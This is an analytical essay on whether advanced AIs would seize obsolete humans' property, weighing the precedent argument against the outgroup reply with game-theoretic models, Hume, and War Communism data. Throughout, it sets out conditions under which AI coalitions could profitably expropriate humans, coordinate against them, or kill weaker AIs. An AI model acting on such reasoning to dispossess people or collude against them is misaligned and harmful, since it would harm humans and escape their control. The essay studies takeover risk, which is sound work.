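# Would seizing human property endanger advanced AIs' own property?

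## What is the dispute, and what kind of future does it assume?

Expropriation means taking an owner's property without consent or fair payment, by force or by a change of law. Writers on the long-term future of AI disagree about whether advanced AIs would expropriate humans once humans are too weak to resist and no longer do any work worth paying for. The AIs would gain land, factories and computers, and no human could punish them for it. Some of these writers nonetheless expect AIs to hold back out of self-interest.

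According to the precedent argument, AIs would spare human property because seizing it would make every owner's property, including their own, less secure. An AI that owns shares and data centres wants to keep them. If AIs seize one group's property today, each AI has to wonder whether its own will be seized next. Guive Assadi makes this argument in *The case for AI property rights*, an essay last edited in January 2026, and refers readers to a related 2009 piece by the economist Robin Hanson.

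Critics answer with the outgroup reply, which holds that a coalition can expropriate one clearly marked group without weakening property rights among its own members. A coalition here means a group of agents who act together and are jointly strong enough to impose an outcome on the rest. To mark the group it expropriates, it only needs a trait that everyone can see, such as being a biological human. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that two AIs could agree on what belongs to each of them and leave humans out of the agreement. They compare this to a farmer taking eggs from a hen, which nobody watching would consider theft.

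### What a property right consists of

In *A Positive Account of Rights* (2010), the economist David Friedman describes a kind of property right that is more basic than a legal one because it is a fact about behaviour. You have this right to your house if the consequences of taking it from you are bad enough that other people probably won't. Written law isn't enough to create such a right. If your house is yours because the police will remove an intruder, something must make the police come, and something else must make that happen in turn. Friedman's example of law without police is saga-era Iceland, which had courts but no executive branch, so a plaintiff who won a case had to enforce the judgment personally, with the backing of kin and allies.

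Suppose a woman comes home and finds a stranger in her kitchen who announces that the house is now his. Neither of them could hold it against the whole street, so the outcome depends on whom the neighbours, the locksmith, the bank and the police side with. Suppose there are ten such bystanders, and whoever has more of them gets the house. Each bystander gains 1 for backing the winner and loses 1 for backing the loser, so each does better by backing whichever person they expect the other nine to back. Game theorists call this a coordination game, meaning that each player wants to match what the others do and more than one way of matching is stable.

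The woman has the deed, the key, and neighbours who have known the house as hers for years. These make her ownership a focal point, even though nothing in those payoffs favours her. A focal point, which many writers call a "Schelling point" after the economist Thomas Schelling, is an outcome that people settle on without agreement because each expects the others to do so. The stranger can work this out too, which is why strangers seldom try to take a house. Friedman thinks civil order as a whole is a very elaborate focal point, made up of countless boundaries that people recognise and will accept considerable losses to defend.

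Such lines give people a reason to fight over small things. In another version of the essay, Friedman considers a neighbour who demands a modest payment for not making a nuisance of himself. Paying would be cheaper than resisting, but there is no obvious limit to what he or anyone else might demand next. Friedman explains Britain's costly defence of a few sparsely inhabited islands near the South Pole in the same way, since giving them up would have put more valuable territory at risk. Both are ordinary examples of reasoning from precedent, in which owners defend their own property. The precedent argument about AIs goes further, because AIs would have to treat an attack on *human* property as an attack on a line that protects them too.

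In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, Katja Grace describes law as a way for people to escape a situation where the strongest coalition takes what it likes. A very large group commits in advance to side with whoever is being dominated in any smaller conflict, so a would-be robber has to face everyone else as well as the victim. This lasts as long as most of the group, weighted by power, keeps the commitment. A single member who breaks it invites punishment, and a majority can break it safely only if its members all do so at once.

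The two camps disagree about whom such an expectation covers. People might expect one another to back whoever holds the deed, or only deed holders who belong to their own group, and either expectation could work as a focal point. Assadi thinks that AIs would inherit the wider expectation and would damage it by robbing humans. Yudkowsky and Soares think that AIs could run a perfectly good property system on the narrower one. Friedman's account of rights fits both views, because it explains why owners need a line that others recognise but not where that line has to be.

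### A world of AI workers and human rentiers

The dispute assumes a future with many AIs that come from different makers, differ in ability, and have lasting goals of their own. In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, host Daniel Filan sketches how the world might look around 2100, and Assadi accepts the sketch. In this scenario, AIs are better than people at some jobs and worse at others for a few decades, so the two work side by side and use the same property system. By 2100, AIs do essentially all the work. They earn money, hold assets, and sell humans what humans want to buy.

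Humans in this world are rentiers, who live on income from property and do no useful work. They might own land, bonds, and shares in companies, including companies that supply AIs with data or computing power. They would not own the AIs, just as nobody today may own a slave. Humans have reached obsolescence, the point at which an agent's work is no longer worth buying, though the agent may still own things.

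AIs currently have no legal rights or duties and belong to whoever creates them, as the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). An owner may copy, alter or delete an AI and keep everything it earns. The debate therefore concerns a possible future in which AIs either own property legally or control it in practice, for instance by running companies. Assadi would give property rights only to later AIs with consistent goals across many settings, not to the AIs of early 2026.

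Yudkowsky and Soares call it a hard question whether there will be many AIs, since one might come to dominate the rest. They assume there will be many only to see what would follow. Assadi thinks many AIs are likely, and expects them to overtake humans at different tasks at different times, and so to spend a long period inside human markets and courts. Assadi argues that by the time human labour is worthless, AIs will depend on a property system they share with humans, with one set of courts, registers, markets and contracts.

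### Why obsolescence makes the question sharper

Until humans are obsolete, trade gives them some protection. Salib and Goldstein use a simple model to compare attacking humans with trading with them. An AI that attacks unsuspecting humans gets a single payoff of 5,000, and the game ends. An AI that trades honestly gets 3 from each exchange and can trade again. After 1,667 exchanges it has earned 5,001, more than it would have gained by attacking. The units are arbitrary, and the model ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein suggest that discounting would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed for trade to win, but it can make attacking the better choice. If each exchange counts for 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000. For trade to win, exchanges have to be very frequent or AIs very patient.

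Discounting stops mattering if humans become obsolete. Once humans have nothing to sell, AIs no longer gain 3 from each exchange, so trade can never add up to 5,000. Salib and Goldstein accept that seizure then becomes the AIs' best strategy, but they doubt that this point is near or certain to come. An AI that is better than humans at every task might still hire them for minor jobs, provided that human labour doesn't use up whatever the AI is shortest of. For example, an AI short of computer chips could pay people in energy. But people need energy to live, so an AI short of energy would do better to take the world's power supply and let humans "starve in the dark". Humans could also sell land or minerals to AIs, but this would keep them useful only until they had sold everything.

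Assadi's version of the argument doesn't depend on trade in labour or on human military strength. Weak groups can make conquest difficult, as insurgencies show, and Filan adds that the more valuable the AIs' possessions are, the more there is for humans to wreck. But the AIs might also be much better at guarding them, and Assadi takes no firm position on this. Salib and Goldstein mostly leave aside AIs that could reliably overpower humanity, because they think law can do little about them. The present dispute is about a group of AIs with that much power.

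Grace starts from a rule that makes it easy to see what remains. Let *V* be the value of human property to the AIs, *C* the cost of taking it, and *P* the value of whatever humans would produce with it if left alone. Seizure looks worthwhile when

*V* − *C* > *P*.

Obsolescence pushes *P* towards zero, and military weakness does the same to *C*. At that point AIs gain from seizure whenever human property is worth anything to them. Grace objects that this is how one powerful AI would reason about one person, and that it may not carry over to a society with many of each. In such a society there is a further cost, *D*, the harm that a seizure does to the AIs' own security as owners, and the condition becomes

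*V* − *C* − *D* > *P*.

Defenders of the precedent argument believe that *D* is very large, while those who give the outgroup reply believe it is close to zero when the victims are a marked outgroup. AIs that cared about humans might spare them whatever the value of *D*, but neither side relies on that. In a world of human rentiers, then, *D* has to provide nearly all of the AIs' reason not to seize human property.

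### Seizure, taxation and competition

Humans could lose wealth without being expropriated. A tax, for example, takes money from people who may not want to pay it, but it applies a general rule and they remain owners. An annual levy of 2 percent on all large fortunes, human and AI, is a tax, while a levy of 100 percent on the fortunes of biological humans is a seizure, even if legislators call it a tax.

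Conquerors have sometimes preferred taxes for selfish reasons. Assadi retells a story about the Mongols in China, who planned to kill the inhabitants and turn their fields into pasture until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to let the farmers keep working and tax them. This is a weak precedent for humans who live off their property, because the Mongols needed the farmers' work to have anything to tax, while land and machines that AIs already operate would yield just as much without their human owners.

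Competition can shrink the human share of wealth without anyone taking anything. Suppose that humans begin with 100 units of wealth and AIs with 10. Humans spend most of their income, so their wealth grows by 2 percent a year, while AIs save their wages, so theirs grows by 10 percent. The AIs catch up after about 30 years. After 60 years, humans are more than three times as rich as they were at the start but own only about a tenth of all wealth. The dispute is about what happens to that tenth. Assadi expects a shift like this almost regardless of policy, and sees no reason for humans to fight a war over it if AIs have property rights. But Assadi agrees with Filan that some AIs might still start a war with humans. The shift could make humans an easier target, since a group with a tenth of the wealth has less to spend on allies.

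A seizure can also be total or partial. Assadi argues mainly against total expropriation. When Filan suggests that AIs might take only some human property, Assadi agrees that partial seizures can be economically rational. They discuss the example of Thomas Jefferson's policy towards Native Americans, which Assadi describes as a half-forced sale in which the tribes would give up most of their land in return for ploughs and training in modern farming. Assadi calls the plan rational without calling it just. This limits the precedent argument, because owners who see others lose a tenth of their property have less to fear than owners who see others lose everything. A modest seizure by AIs might therefore do little to reduce other owners' confidence that their property is safe.

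AIs that wanted people's resources would have little reason to kill them. Most of the matter that humans control is outside their bodies, as Assadi observes, so killing people would add almost nothing to what AIs could get by robbing them. Filan replies that people need some of that outside matter to live. In this future, people who live on income from property and lose everything can't find a job, because nobody is hiring humans, and can't grow food without land. Unless someone chose to feed them, they would starve within weeks, even if no AI had tried to kill them. A partial seizure could leave them enough to live on.

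## How is taking human property supposed to endanger the AIs that take it?

Defenders of the precedent argument have to explain how taking human property would make the AIs' own property less secure, and why that harm, *D*, would outweigh the value of everything humans own. Some of their explanations are decades old.

### Short people, retirees and Alaskans

An early version comes from Robin Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994), an essay about "uploads", or working software copies of human brains. Hanson expected uploads to multiply quickly and do much of the world's work, often on borrowed money. They might then seize everyone else's capital and refuse to repay their loans. Hanson compared this to short people killing all the tall people one night. Short people could plausibly succeed if they all acted together, but they know that "all the blond people might go next week", and many short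 people are blond. Anyone who joins the first massacre could be a victim of the next. In a footnote, Hanson extended the argument to AIs capable of wanting to revolt.

In a 2009 blog post, Hanson compared humans in a world of far more capable robots to a woman choosing a country to retire in. She has few skills left to sell, so she cares less about the inhabitants' values than about whether they will respect her property. Readers worried that the robots would exterminate everyone. Hanson replied the next day, in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, that people could already exterminate retirees but don't. He argued that killing them would take a lot of organising, and that one success would make it easier to go after other small groups, so everyone would grow more afraid of being "eaten" in a later round. Hanson thinks that robots living under the same law as humans would have no more reason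 to kill them than people now have to kill everyone over 100.

Retirees are a better comparison than tall people, because they don't work either. But people have other reasons to leave them alone, such as being fond of their parents and expecting to grow old themselves. Katja Grace, whose account of law as a standing promise to side with victims builds on Hanson's idea, recognises this problem. Grace suspects that most people would refuse to rob a powerless minority even if they could do it safely and everything would go back to normal afterwards. The safety of the elderly or the left-handed is therefore weak evidence that law is what protects them. Criminals and hated minorities would make a better test, because most people wouldn't mind robbing them. Grace has the impression, without having looked into it extensively, that such groups fare badly but still better than they would without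 law.

Matthew Barnett applies the argument to property as well as to killing. Barnett grants that AIs acting together could easily defeat humans, but says that humans that weak wouldn't threaten them, any more than a minimum-wage worker threatens Jeff Bezos. AIs could become far richer than humans just by selling their work. They would also want protection from theft by other AIs, which gives them a reason not to weaken property norms by robbing humans. Barnett compares this to a country that took the wealth of everyone over 80 and left everyone else wondering who was next. The point about norms matters most, because even a rich AI that felt no threat from humans would gain slightly by taking their land.

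Guive Assadi uses the example of Alaska, where everything apart from federal property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could strip Alaskans of their rights by constitutional amendment, and they would easily win a civil war. Assadi thinks other Americans refrain partly out of concern for Alaskans, but mainly because a total expropriation would destroy trust in property and ruin the economy. They would also gain little, since $1 trillion shared among some 340 million people is about $3,000 each, which would not make up for living in a country where a majority of states can do this to any of the others.

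Filan objects that other Americans are in much the same position as Alaskans, whereas humans who produce nothing are in a very different position from AIs that do all the work. After Alaska, a new coalition could single out any remaining state in the same way, perhaps starting with Wyoming. It is much less obvious who would come next after "all biological humans". Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to leading AI developers. This gives Assadi a professional interest in the debate, but it has no bearing on whether the argument is sound.

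### How the damage would reach the AIs

These writers switch between three kinds of damage. An AI that helps to rob humans might be the next victim, it might make later seizures easier to organise, or other agents might work, invest and trade less. These need separate treatment because they affect different AIs.

Assadi illustrates the fear of being next with three grades of AI that work together, from A (the weakest) to C (the strongest). If the B and C AIs rob humans, the A AIs can see that they are the weakest group left. They may also expect their work to lose its value one day, as human work did. So they have a reason to oppose the seizure even if they would get a share of the proceeds. The C AIs have no such reason as long as they expect to remain the strongest. Fear of being next therefore protects humans only if the AIs that feel it are powerful enough to stop the ones that don't.

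A successful seizure could also make the next one easier to organise. The first is hard because, on Grace's account, a majority has to switch sides at once, and anyone the plotters approach has good reason to report them, since joining or even keeping quiet risks punishment. If each member of a plot has a 1 percent chance of giving it away, a plot with 3 members has a 97 percent chance of staying secret, one with 100 members has a 37 percent chance, and one with 500 has less than a 1 percent chance. This fits Grace's view that a takeover would be much easier to organise for three agents with as much power as everyone else combined than for millions of agents.

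A successful seizure of human property would make AIs more willing to join another. Suppose an AI would gain 1 unit of wealth from joining a successful plot and lose 20 from joining a failed one. It should join only if it thinks the plot has a better than 95 percent chance of working. Few AIs would be that confident before any seizure has happened, but once they have seen a majority form and get away with it, they will expect others to join the next attempt. Hanson makes a similar point about the effort of organising. A coalition will only target victims who own enough to justify that effort, so when organising gets easier, smaller groups become worth robbing. But the first seizure directly shows AIs only that a majority will turn on *humans*, and Grace concedes that they may treat this as a special case if the line between humans and AIs is obvious enough.

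The strongest AIs might be confident that no coalition will rob them, but they still need others to work for and trade with them. Assadi gives the example of a restaurant owner who thinks someone may take the restaurant tomorrow and so doesn't bother to clean the floors. If many owners think like this, there is less to buy, even for those whose own property is safe. In Filan's version, the strongest AIs do 60 percent of the world's work, weaker AIs do 40 percent, and humans do none. The weaker AIs see what happened to the humans and refuse to work for the same wages.

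The pay rise would not have to be large to cancel the gain from taking human property. Suppose the economy yields 100 units of income a year, of which human property brings in 1 unit and the weaker AIs earn 40 in wages, all paid by the strongest AIs. By taking everything humans own, the strongest AIs gain 1 unit a year. If the weaker AIs then demand 2.5 percent more pay, meeting that demand costs the strongest AIs the same 1 unit a year.

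Filan replies that the strongest AIs could kill the weaker ones too and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, which no human conqueror has been able to do. Assadi answers that computers are easier to break than land, so AIs facing expropriation could destroy the computers the attackers wanted. Some jobs may also suit small, simple AIs, in which case the winners would have to build replacements for the ones they had killed. Both accept that it is unclear how easily anyone could break such valuable computers.

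These kinds of damage depend on one another. Weaker AIs will demand higher wages only if they fear for their own property, and they will fear for it more if seizures are becoming easier to organise. If they think the robbery of humans doesn't affect them, they will keep working as before, and the AIs would face only the direct disruption. For instance, AIs that had lent money to humans or sold them things would lose debtors and customers, although whoever took the property could spend the income from it instead.

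### What happened under War Communism

Assadi's main evidence that attacks on property ruin economies comes from Soviet Russia. Between 1918 and 1921, under War Communism, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned peasants' produce and tried to eliminate private trade. Lenin predicted that Russia would be the greatest state in the world within half a year, but Assadi told Filan that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent, while Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 percent of their population.

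Economic historians have reached similar figures. *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery* (Markevich and Harrison, 2011) estimates annual output on the territory that became the Soviet Union. The table gives these estimates as percentages of 1913 output.

| Year | National income | Large-scale industry | Agriculture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | 82 | 73 | 80 |
| 1918 | 50 | 31 | 61 |
| 1919 | 43 | 17 | 53 |
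| 1921 | 38 | 16 | 45 |

Between 1917 and 1921, large-scale industry shrank by 78 percent and agriculture by 44 percent, close to what Assadi says. Industry as a whole, including small workshops, shrank by about two-thirds. Assadi is also roughly right about the cities. Koenker (1985), in *Urbanization and Deurbanization in the Russian Revolution and Civil War*, reports that Petrograd's population fell from 2.5 million in 1917 to 700,000 in 1920, and Moscow's from 2 million to about 1 million. Together the two cities lost 62 percent of their population.

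Markevich and Harrison think that confiscation did more harm than the fighting, although Russia was at war for most of this time and national income had already fallen by 18 percent in 1917, when the Bolsheviks took power in October. Output fell most steeply before the heaviest fighting between the Red and White armies, and half of the total decline in large-scale industry came in 1918. Harrison and Markevich (2012), in *Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922*, add that from 1917 to 1919 peasants cut their sowings by a fifth in provinces with fighting and by 12 percent even in provinces without any.

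Other things went wrong too. Germany seized Ukraine, which had grown two-fifths of the 1913 grain harvest. Prices rose by more than 20 percent a month, and unusually bad weather damaged the crops of 1921. Even before the government started taking grain, factories had so few goods to trade for it that peasants had little reason to grow a surplus. Harrison and Markevich call the causal links between the shocks contentious.

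The emptying of the cities is weaker evidence about property than the fall in output. Petrograd's industrial workforce fell from 406,000 in January 1917 to 123,000 by the middle of 1920, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Depopulation of the Cities*. Lenin said that the workers had run away from hunger. Many had somewhere to go because, as Koenker explains, married men often worked in the city while their wives and children stayed in the village. Some cities close to sources of grain grew, including Samara, on the Volga, which went from 96,000 people in 1910 to 177,000 in 1920.

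Assadi has good grounds for blaming much of the collapse on confiscation, but War Communism attacked almost everyone's property. The Bolsheviks seized noble estates, church property, banks, factories and the peasants' grain, and by November 1920 they had nationalised even workshops with one or two workers. A peasant who planted less because officials would take the surplus was reacting to his own losses and didn't have to learn from anyone else's. The precedent argument works only if AIs react badly to a seizure that leaves their own property alone. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept everything Assadi says about Russia, since they expect AIs to keep property secure among themselves.

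When the Bolsheviks abolished the great landed estates, peasant communities took most of the land, and often also absorbed the enclosed farms of peasants who had left the commune. Harrison and Markevich note that this earned the Bolsheviks some loyalty from the peasants. Within months, the government was requisitioning the peasants' grain. People who had gained from robbing one group had become victims themselves, much as Hanson would predict, but the danger hadn't deterred them. The first seizure probably didn't lead to the second, since the government had hungry cities and an army to feed and would likely have taken the grain anyway.

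Assadi also imagines AIs saying to themselves, "first they came for the humans, and I did not speak out". The line adapts a warning by Martin Niemöller, a Lutheran pastor in Nazi Germany. In Assadi's account, Niemöller supported Hitler at first and did not object to discrimination against Jews. He turned against the regime when it began to target Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, including members of his congregation, and concluded that people protect themselves by respecting the rights of others.

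Niemöller's experience is a reason to distrust a government that persecutes one group, because the same government may choose more victims later. It is not evidence that a limited seizure leads *other* coalitions to form, or that owners outside the targeted group stop working and investing. The regime reached Niemöller's congregation by counting as Jews people whom he counted as Christians, so the case is as much about who belonged to the targeted group as about the precedent set by persecuting it. Like the Russian peasants, Niemöller saw the danger only after it had reached people close to him. AIs might be more far-sighted, but they can't use his experience to estimate how likely it is that robbing humans would endanger their own property.

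### How much added risk would deter a seizure?

A simple calculation shows how large the risk would have to be to deter the AIs. Suppose a world has 100 units of wealth, of which humans own 1 and AIs own 99. The AIs can take the human property at no cost, and they divide it in proportion to what they already own, so an AI with 9.9 units would then have 10. If the seizure also gave that AI an extra 1 percent chance of losing everything, it would end up with 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 units on average, the same as before. A risk-neutral AI, which cares only about this average, would be indifferent between seizing the property and leaving it alone.

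The same reasoning works for any human share of wealth, *h*. An AI that owns *w* before the seizure owns *w*/(1 − *h*) after it. If *p* is the added risk of losing everything, seizure pays when

(1 − *p*) × *w*/(1 − *h*) > *w*,

which simplifies to

*p* < *h*.

An AI expects to lose by seizing human property if doing so raises its risk of losing its own property by more than the human share of all wealth. This threshold is 1 percent if humans own 1 percent of wealth, and 50 percent if they own half. It is the same for large and small owners because the AI's own wealth cancels out of the calculation. Only the risk added by the seizure counts, since stronger AIs might rob weaker ones whether or not humans are robbed.

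This means that a smaller risk is enough to deter a seizure as AI wealth outgrows human wealth. In the earlier example, the human share of wealth falls from about half after 30 years to a tenth after 60, and it would reach 1 percent after 90. The risk needed to deter a seizure would equal the human share at each point. By year 90, humans would be almost six times as rich as at the start but a much less tempting target, because their property would add so little to what the AIs already had.

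The fear of precedent therefore deters AIs least early on, when humans own the most. If AIs became strong enough to take human property while humans still owned half the world, a 40 percent risk of losing everything would not be enough to stop them. Policies that keep wealth in human hands for longer also leave more for AIs to take. But people who own half the world can pay for defences and allies, and whatever they destroy while resisting reduces what AIs would gain. If humans owned a tenth of all wealth and half of that was lost in the fighting, the risk needed to deter AIs would drop from 10 percent to about 5 percent.

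A 1 percent threshold is low, especially for AIs that plan far ahead. Consider an AI that lives on the income from its property and values each year's income 5 percent less than the year before. If humans own 1 percent of all wealth, an added annual risk of about 1 in 2,000 would cancel the gain from robbing them. For a more patient AI, which discounts by only 1 percent a year, about 1 in 10,000 would be enough. Critics of the precedent argument who have such a late date in mind therefore have to show that the added risk is close to zero, not just small.

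The thresholds are higher if AIs stand to lose only part of their wealth. If a later seizure would take a fraction *f* of what an AI owns, robbing humans is profitable as long as *p* is less than *h*/*f*.

| Human share of all wealth | AI could lose everything | AI could lose half | AI could lose a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 10% | 10% | 20% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | no risk is enough |

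If humans own half of all wealth and AIs expect that seizing it would put at most a tenth of their own at risk, the AIs gain more than they lose even if they are certain to lose that tenth. The argument therefore works only if AIs fear heavy losses, at least while humans are still rich.

AIs that dislike risk would be easier to deter. Suppose that an AI values every doubling of its wealth equally, that it could lose 90 percent of what it owns, and that humans own 1 percent of all wealth. It would refuse to take part if the added risk were more than about 0.4 percent, compared with 1.1 percent for an AI that is neutral about risk. The risk AIs would accept also depends on how they divide the seized property. If a coalition with 60 percent of all AI wealth kept everything, its members would accept an added risk of up to 1.7 percent. AIs outside the coalition would gain nothing, so any added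 risk would give them a reason to object.

The calculation also leaves out what an AI could gain from later seizures. Imagine ten AIs with 10 units each. A coalition of nine picks one victim at random and shares out its property, so that each of the nine has 11.1 units. Before the pick, every AI has a 90 percent chance of ending up with 11.1 units, which is worth 10 units on average. A risk-neutral AI therefore has reason to fear the precedent only if it is more likely than others to be picked, or if seizures also destroy wealth. In Russia, for example, output fell by more than half between 1917 and 1921. If AIs expected a collapse to reduce their wealth by as much, a 2 percent chance of causing one would be enough to stop them from robbing humans who owned 1 percent of the world.

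## Why might AIs rob humans and still trust one another?

Critics of the precedent argument need a reason to think that robbing humans would add almost nothing to an AI's own risk of being robbed. Yudkowsky and Soares base theirs on how AIs might agree on who owns what.

### Two AIs and a hen

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two AIs agreeing to leave each other's things alone unless they first negotiate a trade that benefits both. The agreement doesn't require them to decide that most of the Earth's resources belong to humans, who couldn't put up much of a fight.

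An AI might worry that if it took human property, other AIs would see it as a thief and refuse to work with it. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is unlikely. If you saw a farmer take a hen's eggs, you would have no reason to hide your wallet from him. An AI could likewise follow a consistent rule of respecting other AIs' property but not humans'. They expect all AIs to prefer this to a "joint hallucination" in which slow, stupid primates own almost everything. They add that AIs might be able to inspect each other's minds, and would then have less need to judge a partner by how it treats humans.

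Nobody ever thought the eggs belonged to the hen, so a farmer who takes them breaks no rule that his neighbours rely on. In the future that Assadi describes, however, a human landowner's deed is in the same register as an AI's, and AIs have spent decades buying land from humans, lending against it and going to court over it. An AI that took this land would be more like a farmer who took eggs from his neighbour's barn. The comparison with the hen would hold only if most AIs had stopped thinking of humans as owners, and each knew that the others had too.

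Yudkowsky and Soares use a second comparison to argue that human ownership wouldn't last. Suppose someone founds a city whose laws give most of the property to ordinary mice. The mice make all the big decisions by running over a board with options written on it, and the human inhabitants are supposed to obey. You can't predict when the humans would take over or what kind of government they would set up, but you can be fairly sure that the mice wouldn't keep their power or property.

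Putting up with senseless orders every day would give people in this city a strong reason to rebel. Humans who owned a tenth of the world and governed nothing would be much less of a nuisance to AIs. They might be more like a baby who inherits a fortune. The baby understands money no better than a mouse does, but trustees manage the fortune, and courts punish them if they steal it. But the judges were once babies themselves, and most care about children. AIs might have no such reasons to look after humans.

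In online debates, other critics have extended the outgroup reply to groups in general. If anyone may steal from anyone, most people spend more on protecting themselves than they gain from theft, so a group benefits from enforcing property rights. But it may benefit even more from rules that protect only its own members. To do this, it needs enough force to defeat outsiders and a marker that lets members attack outsiders without turning on each other. The critics cite American slavery, which lasted for generations alongside secure property among white people. They think AIs could use the distinction between AIs and humans just as easily.

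Defenders of the precedent argument reply that AIs would probably want their property system to be open to everyone, as Bitcoin is, because a system becomes more useful as more agents join it. If 1,000 agents share a system and any two of them can trade, there are 499,500 possible trading pairs. Expelling 100 agents, a tenth of the members, would leave 404,550 pairs, a loss of almost a fifth.

Expelling humans from a property system matters to the remaining members only if humans had something to offer. Humans who do no work can still lend money, sell land and buy things, but AIs that had taken their property could do all of this instead. Newly made AIs deciding where to keep their wealth might prefer a system that includes humans, since a system that has expelled one group may expel another. But an AI that was sure of its own membership would get the same protection from a system that excluded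 humans, plus a share of whatever humans used to own.

The defenders have a better point when they argue that switching systems would be difficult. Assadi accepts that the precedent argument works only if AIs would lose more than they would gain by switching to another focal point. An open system has the advantage of already existing. To exclude humans from it, AIs would have to sort through every company with both human and AI shareholders, and every loan that an AI had secured on a human's house. They would also have to agree to exclude humans rather than some other group, and visible differences alone don't settle that. Germany and Britain fought each other in two world wars, and each had allies that were much less like it.

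### Hume's powerless creatures

The outgroup reply is much older than AI. In the *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the philosopher David Hume argues that justice, by which he mainly means respect for property, exists only because it is useful, and lapses where it would be useless. Nobody owns the air, because there is plenty for everyone. A shipwrecked sailor, he says, commits no crime by grabbing whatever will keep him afloat, no matter whose it is.

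Hume then imagines that we live among creatures that are rational but much weaker than us in body and mind. However badly we treated them, they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". Hume thinks we would have a duty of humanity to treat them gently, but that justice would place no limits on us. They could own things only as long as we let them, and only our compassion and kindness would stop us from taking everything. Rules of property would be useless to us here, because we would never suffer for breaking them.

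Hume did think that property mattered among equals. In his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, he claims that people who break its rules act against their own long-term interests, because violations tend to undermine the general practice. Sugden (2021), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, finds this claim surprising. Hume may have doubted it himself, since in the later work he doesn't contradict a "sensible knave" who expects to profit from an injustice without doing society much harm. Together, the two books contain something like the precedent argument for members of a society and something like the outgroup reply for those too weak to belong to it.

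Hume says that humans clearly stand in this relation to animals. He adds that Europeans were tempted to see Native Americans in the same way, and abandoned justice and even humanity in dealing with them. His third example, women, is more encouraging for the weak. In many countries, men denied women any property, and were strong enough to keep doing so as long as they stuck together. But Hume thought that women could commonly break up the men's alliance and win a share of its privileges. Humans might likewise find allies among the AIs, although obsolete humans would have fewer business partners to turn to.

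Philosophers have long worried about what Hume's reasoning implies for infants and people with severe disabilities from birth. If justice is an arrangement for mutual advantage, those who can't contribute seem to have no claim to it. Sugden answers that, for Hume, duties of humanity can be as strict as duties of justice. A father has to look after his children as surely as a debtor has to repay a loan. In Hume's Britain, the law required every parish to support its destitute inhabitants out of local property taxes. This is a good answer where people feel sympathy for the weak, but it doesn't help against AIs that feel none, and the precedent argument is supposed to work even for them.

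The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf offers an answer that relies less on sympathy. His book *Strategic Justice* (2018), which Sugden is responding to, describes a model in which helping vulnerable people is a convention. This means roughly that everyone follows the rule, expects others to follow it, and prefers to follow it as long as others do.

A convention could protect owners who are no use to anyone. Suppose, for example, that there are ten AIs and one human. Each month, one AI breaks down at random, and it loses 20 units of wealth unless the other nine spend 1 unit each on repairing it. On average, each AI gains 2 units a month from being repaired and spends 0.9 on repairing others, so it is 1.1 units better off. The human never repairs anything, but owns land that yields 1 unit a month. Now suppose that if an AI takes the land, the others won't repair it or let it help repair them.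 A lone robber would gain 1 unit a month from the land but lose the 1.1 from repairs, so it would do better to leave the land alone, even though the human does nothing for it and can't fight back.

The AIs could also have a rule that protects only AIs. If all ten took the land together and kept repairing each other, each would make 1.2 units a month instead of 1.1. Either rule is stable once everyone expects it. Every AI would prefer the narrower rule, but none could establish it alone.

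Sugden objects that Vanderschraaf's convention isn't mutually advantageous, and in this example the AIs certainly gain nothing by including the human. *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, treats Vanderschraaf's model as proof that such a system can protect vulnerable people, but accepts that it won't necessarily do so. Assadi could reply that AIs would inherit the wider rule from humans, and that it would be much harder for millions of AIs to abandon it together than for ten.

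### What would other AIs learn from a robbery?

Even if humans can't punish an AI that robs them, other AIs can refuse to deal with it. Whether they would refuse depends on what they conclude about its character. Suppose that 5 percent of AIs would rob both humans and AIs, 45 percent would rob only humans, and 50 percent would rob no one. Nobody can tell which kind an AI is until it acts. At first, each AI should think there is a 5 percent chance that a new partner would rob other AIs.

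Now suppose the partner robs a human. Out of every 100 AIs, 50 would do this, and 5 of those 50 would rob anyone. The chance that the partner would rob anyone has therefore risen from 5 to 10 percent. If the partner had robbed another AI, the chance would be 100 percent, because only AIs that would rob anyone rob other AIs. This example illustrates the outgroup reply, that robbing a human damages an AI's reputation much less than robbing another AI does.

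The result depends heavily on how many AIs would rob only humans. In the table, that share varies while the share that would rob anyone stays at 5 percent.

| AIs that would rob only humans | Chance that an AI that robs a human would rob anyone |
|---|---|
| 45% | 10% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 1% | 83% |

AIs' expectations about one another can be self-fulfilling. If AIs think that robbing humans but not other AIs is common, an AI can do it without losing much trust, so more of them will. If they think it is rare, an AI that robs humans looks dangerous to everyone, so even AIs with no respect for human property have a reason not to take it.

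The way an AI robs a human also affects how much other AIs should worry. Suppose that taking a piece of land means breaking a kind of contract that AIs also use with each other. AIs that would rob AIs as well as humans would still take the land, but perhaps only a fifth of those that would rob only humans would do so. Then 14 AIs in 100 would take the land, and 5 of those 14, or 36 percent, would rob other AIs too. Other AIs would also have more reason to worry if the owner owed money to AI lenders and the robber ignored their claims.

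A seizure by a whole coalition might not make AIs distrust one another. Suppose a majority of AIs changes the law, and every AI then accepts its share of human property, including those that would never have robbed a human on their own. Because they all did the same thing, they learn nothing about any particular AI, and the chance that a given partner would rob anyone is still 5 percent. They do learn that a majority is willing to rob humans, which might make them fear later majorities, but they have no new reason to distrust their trading partners.

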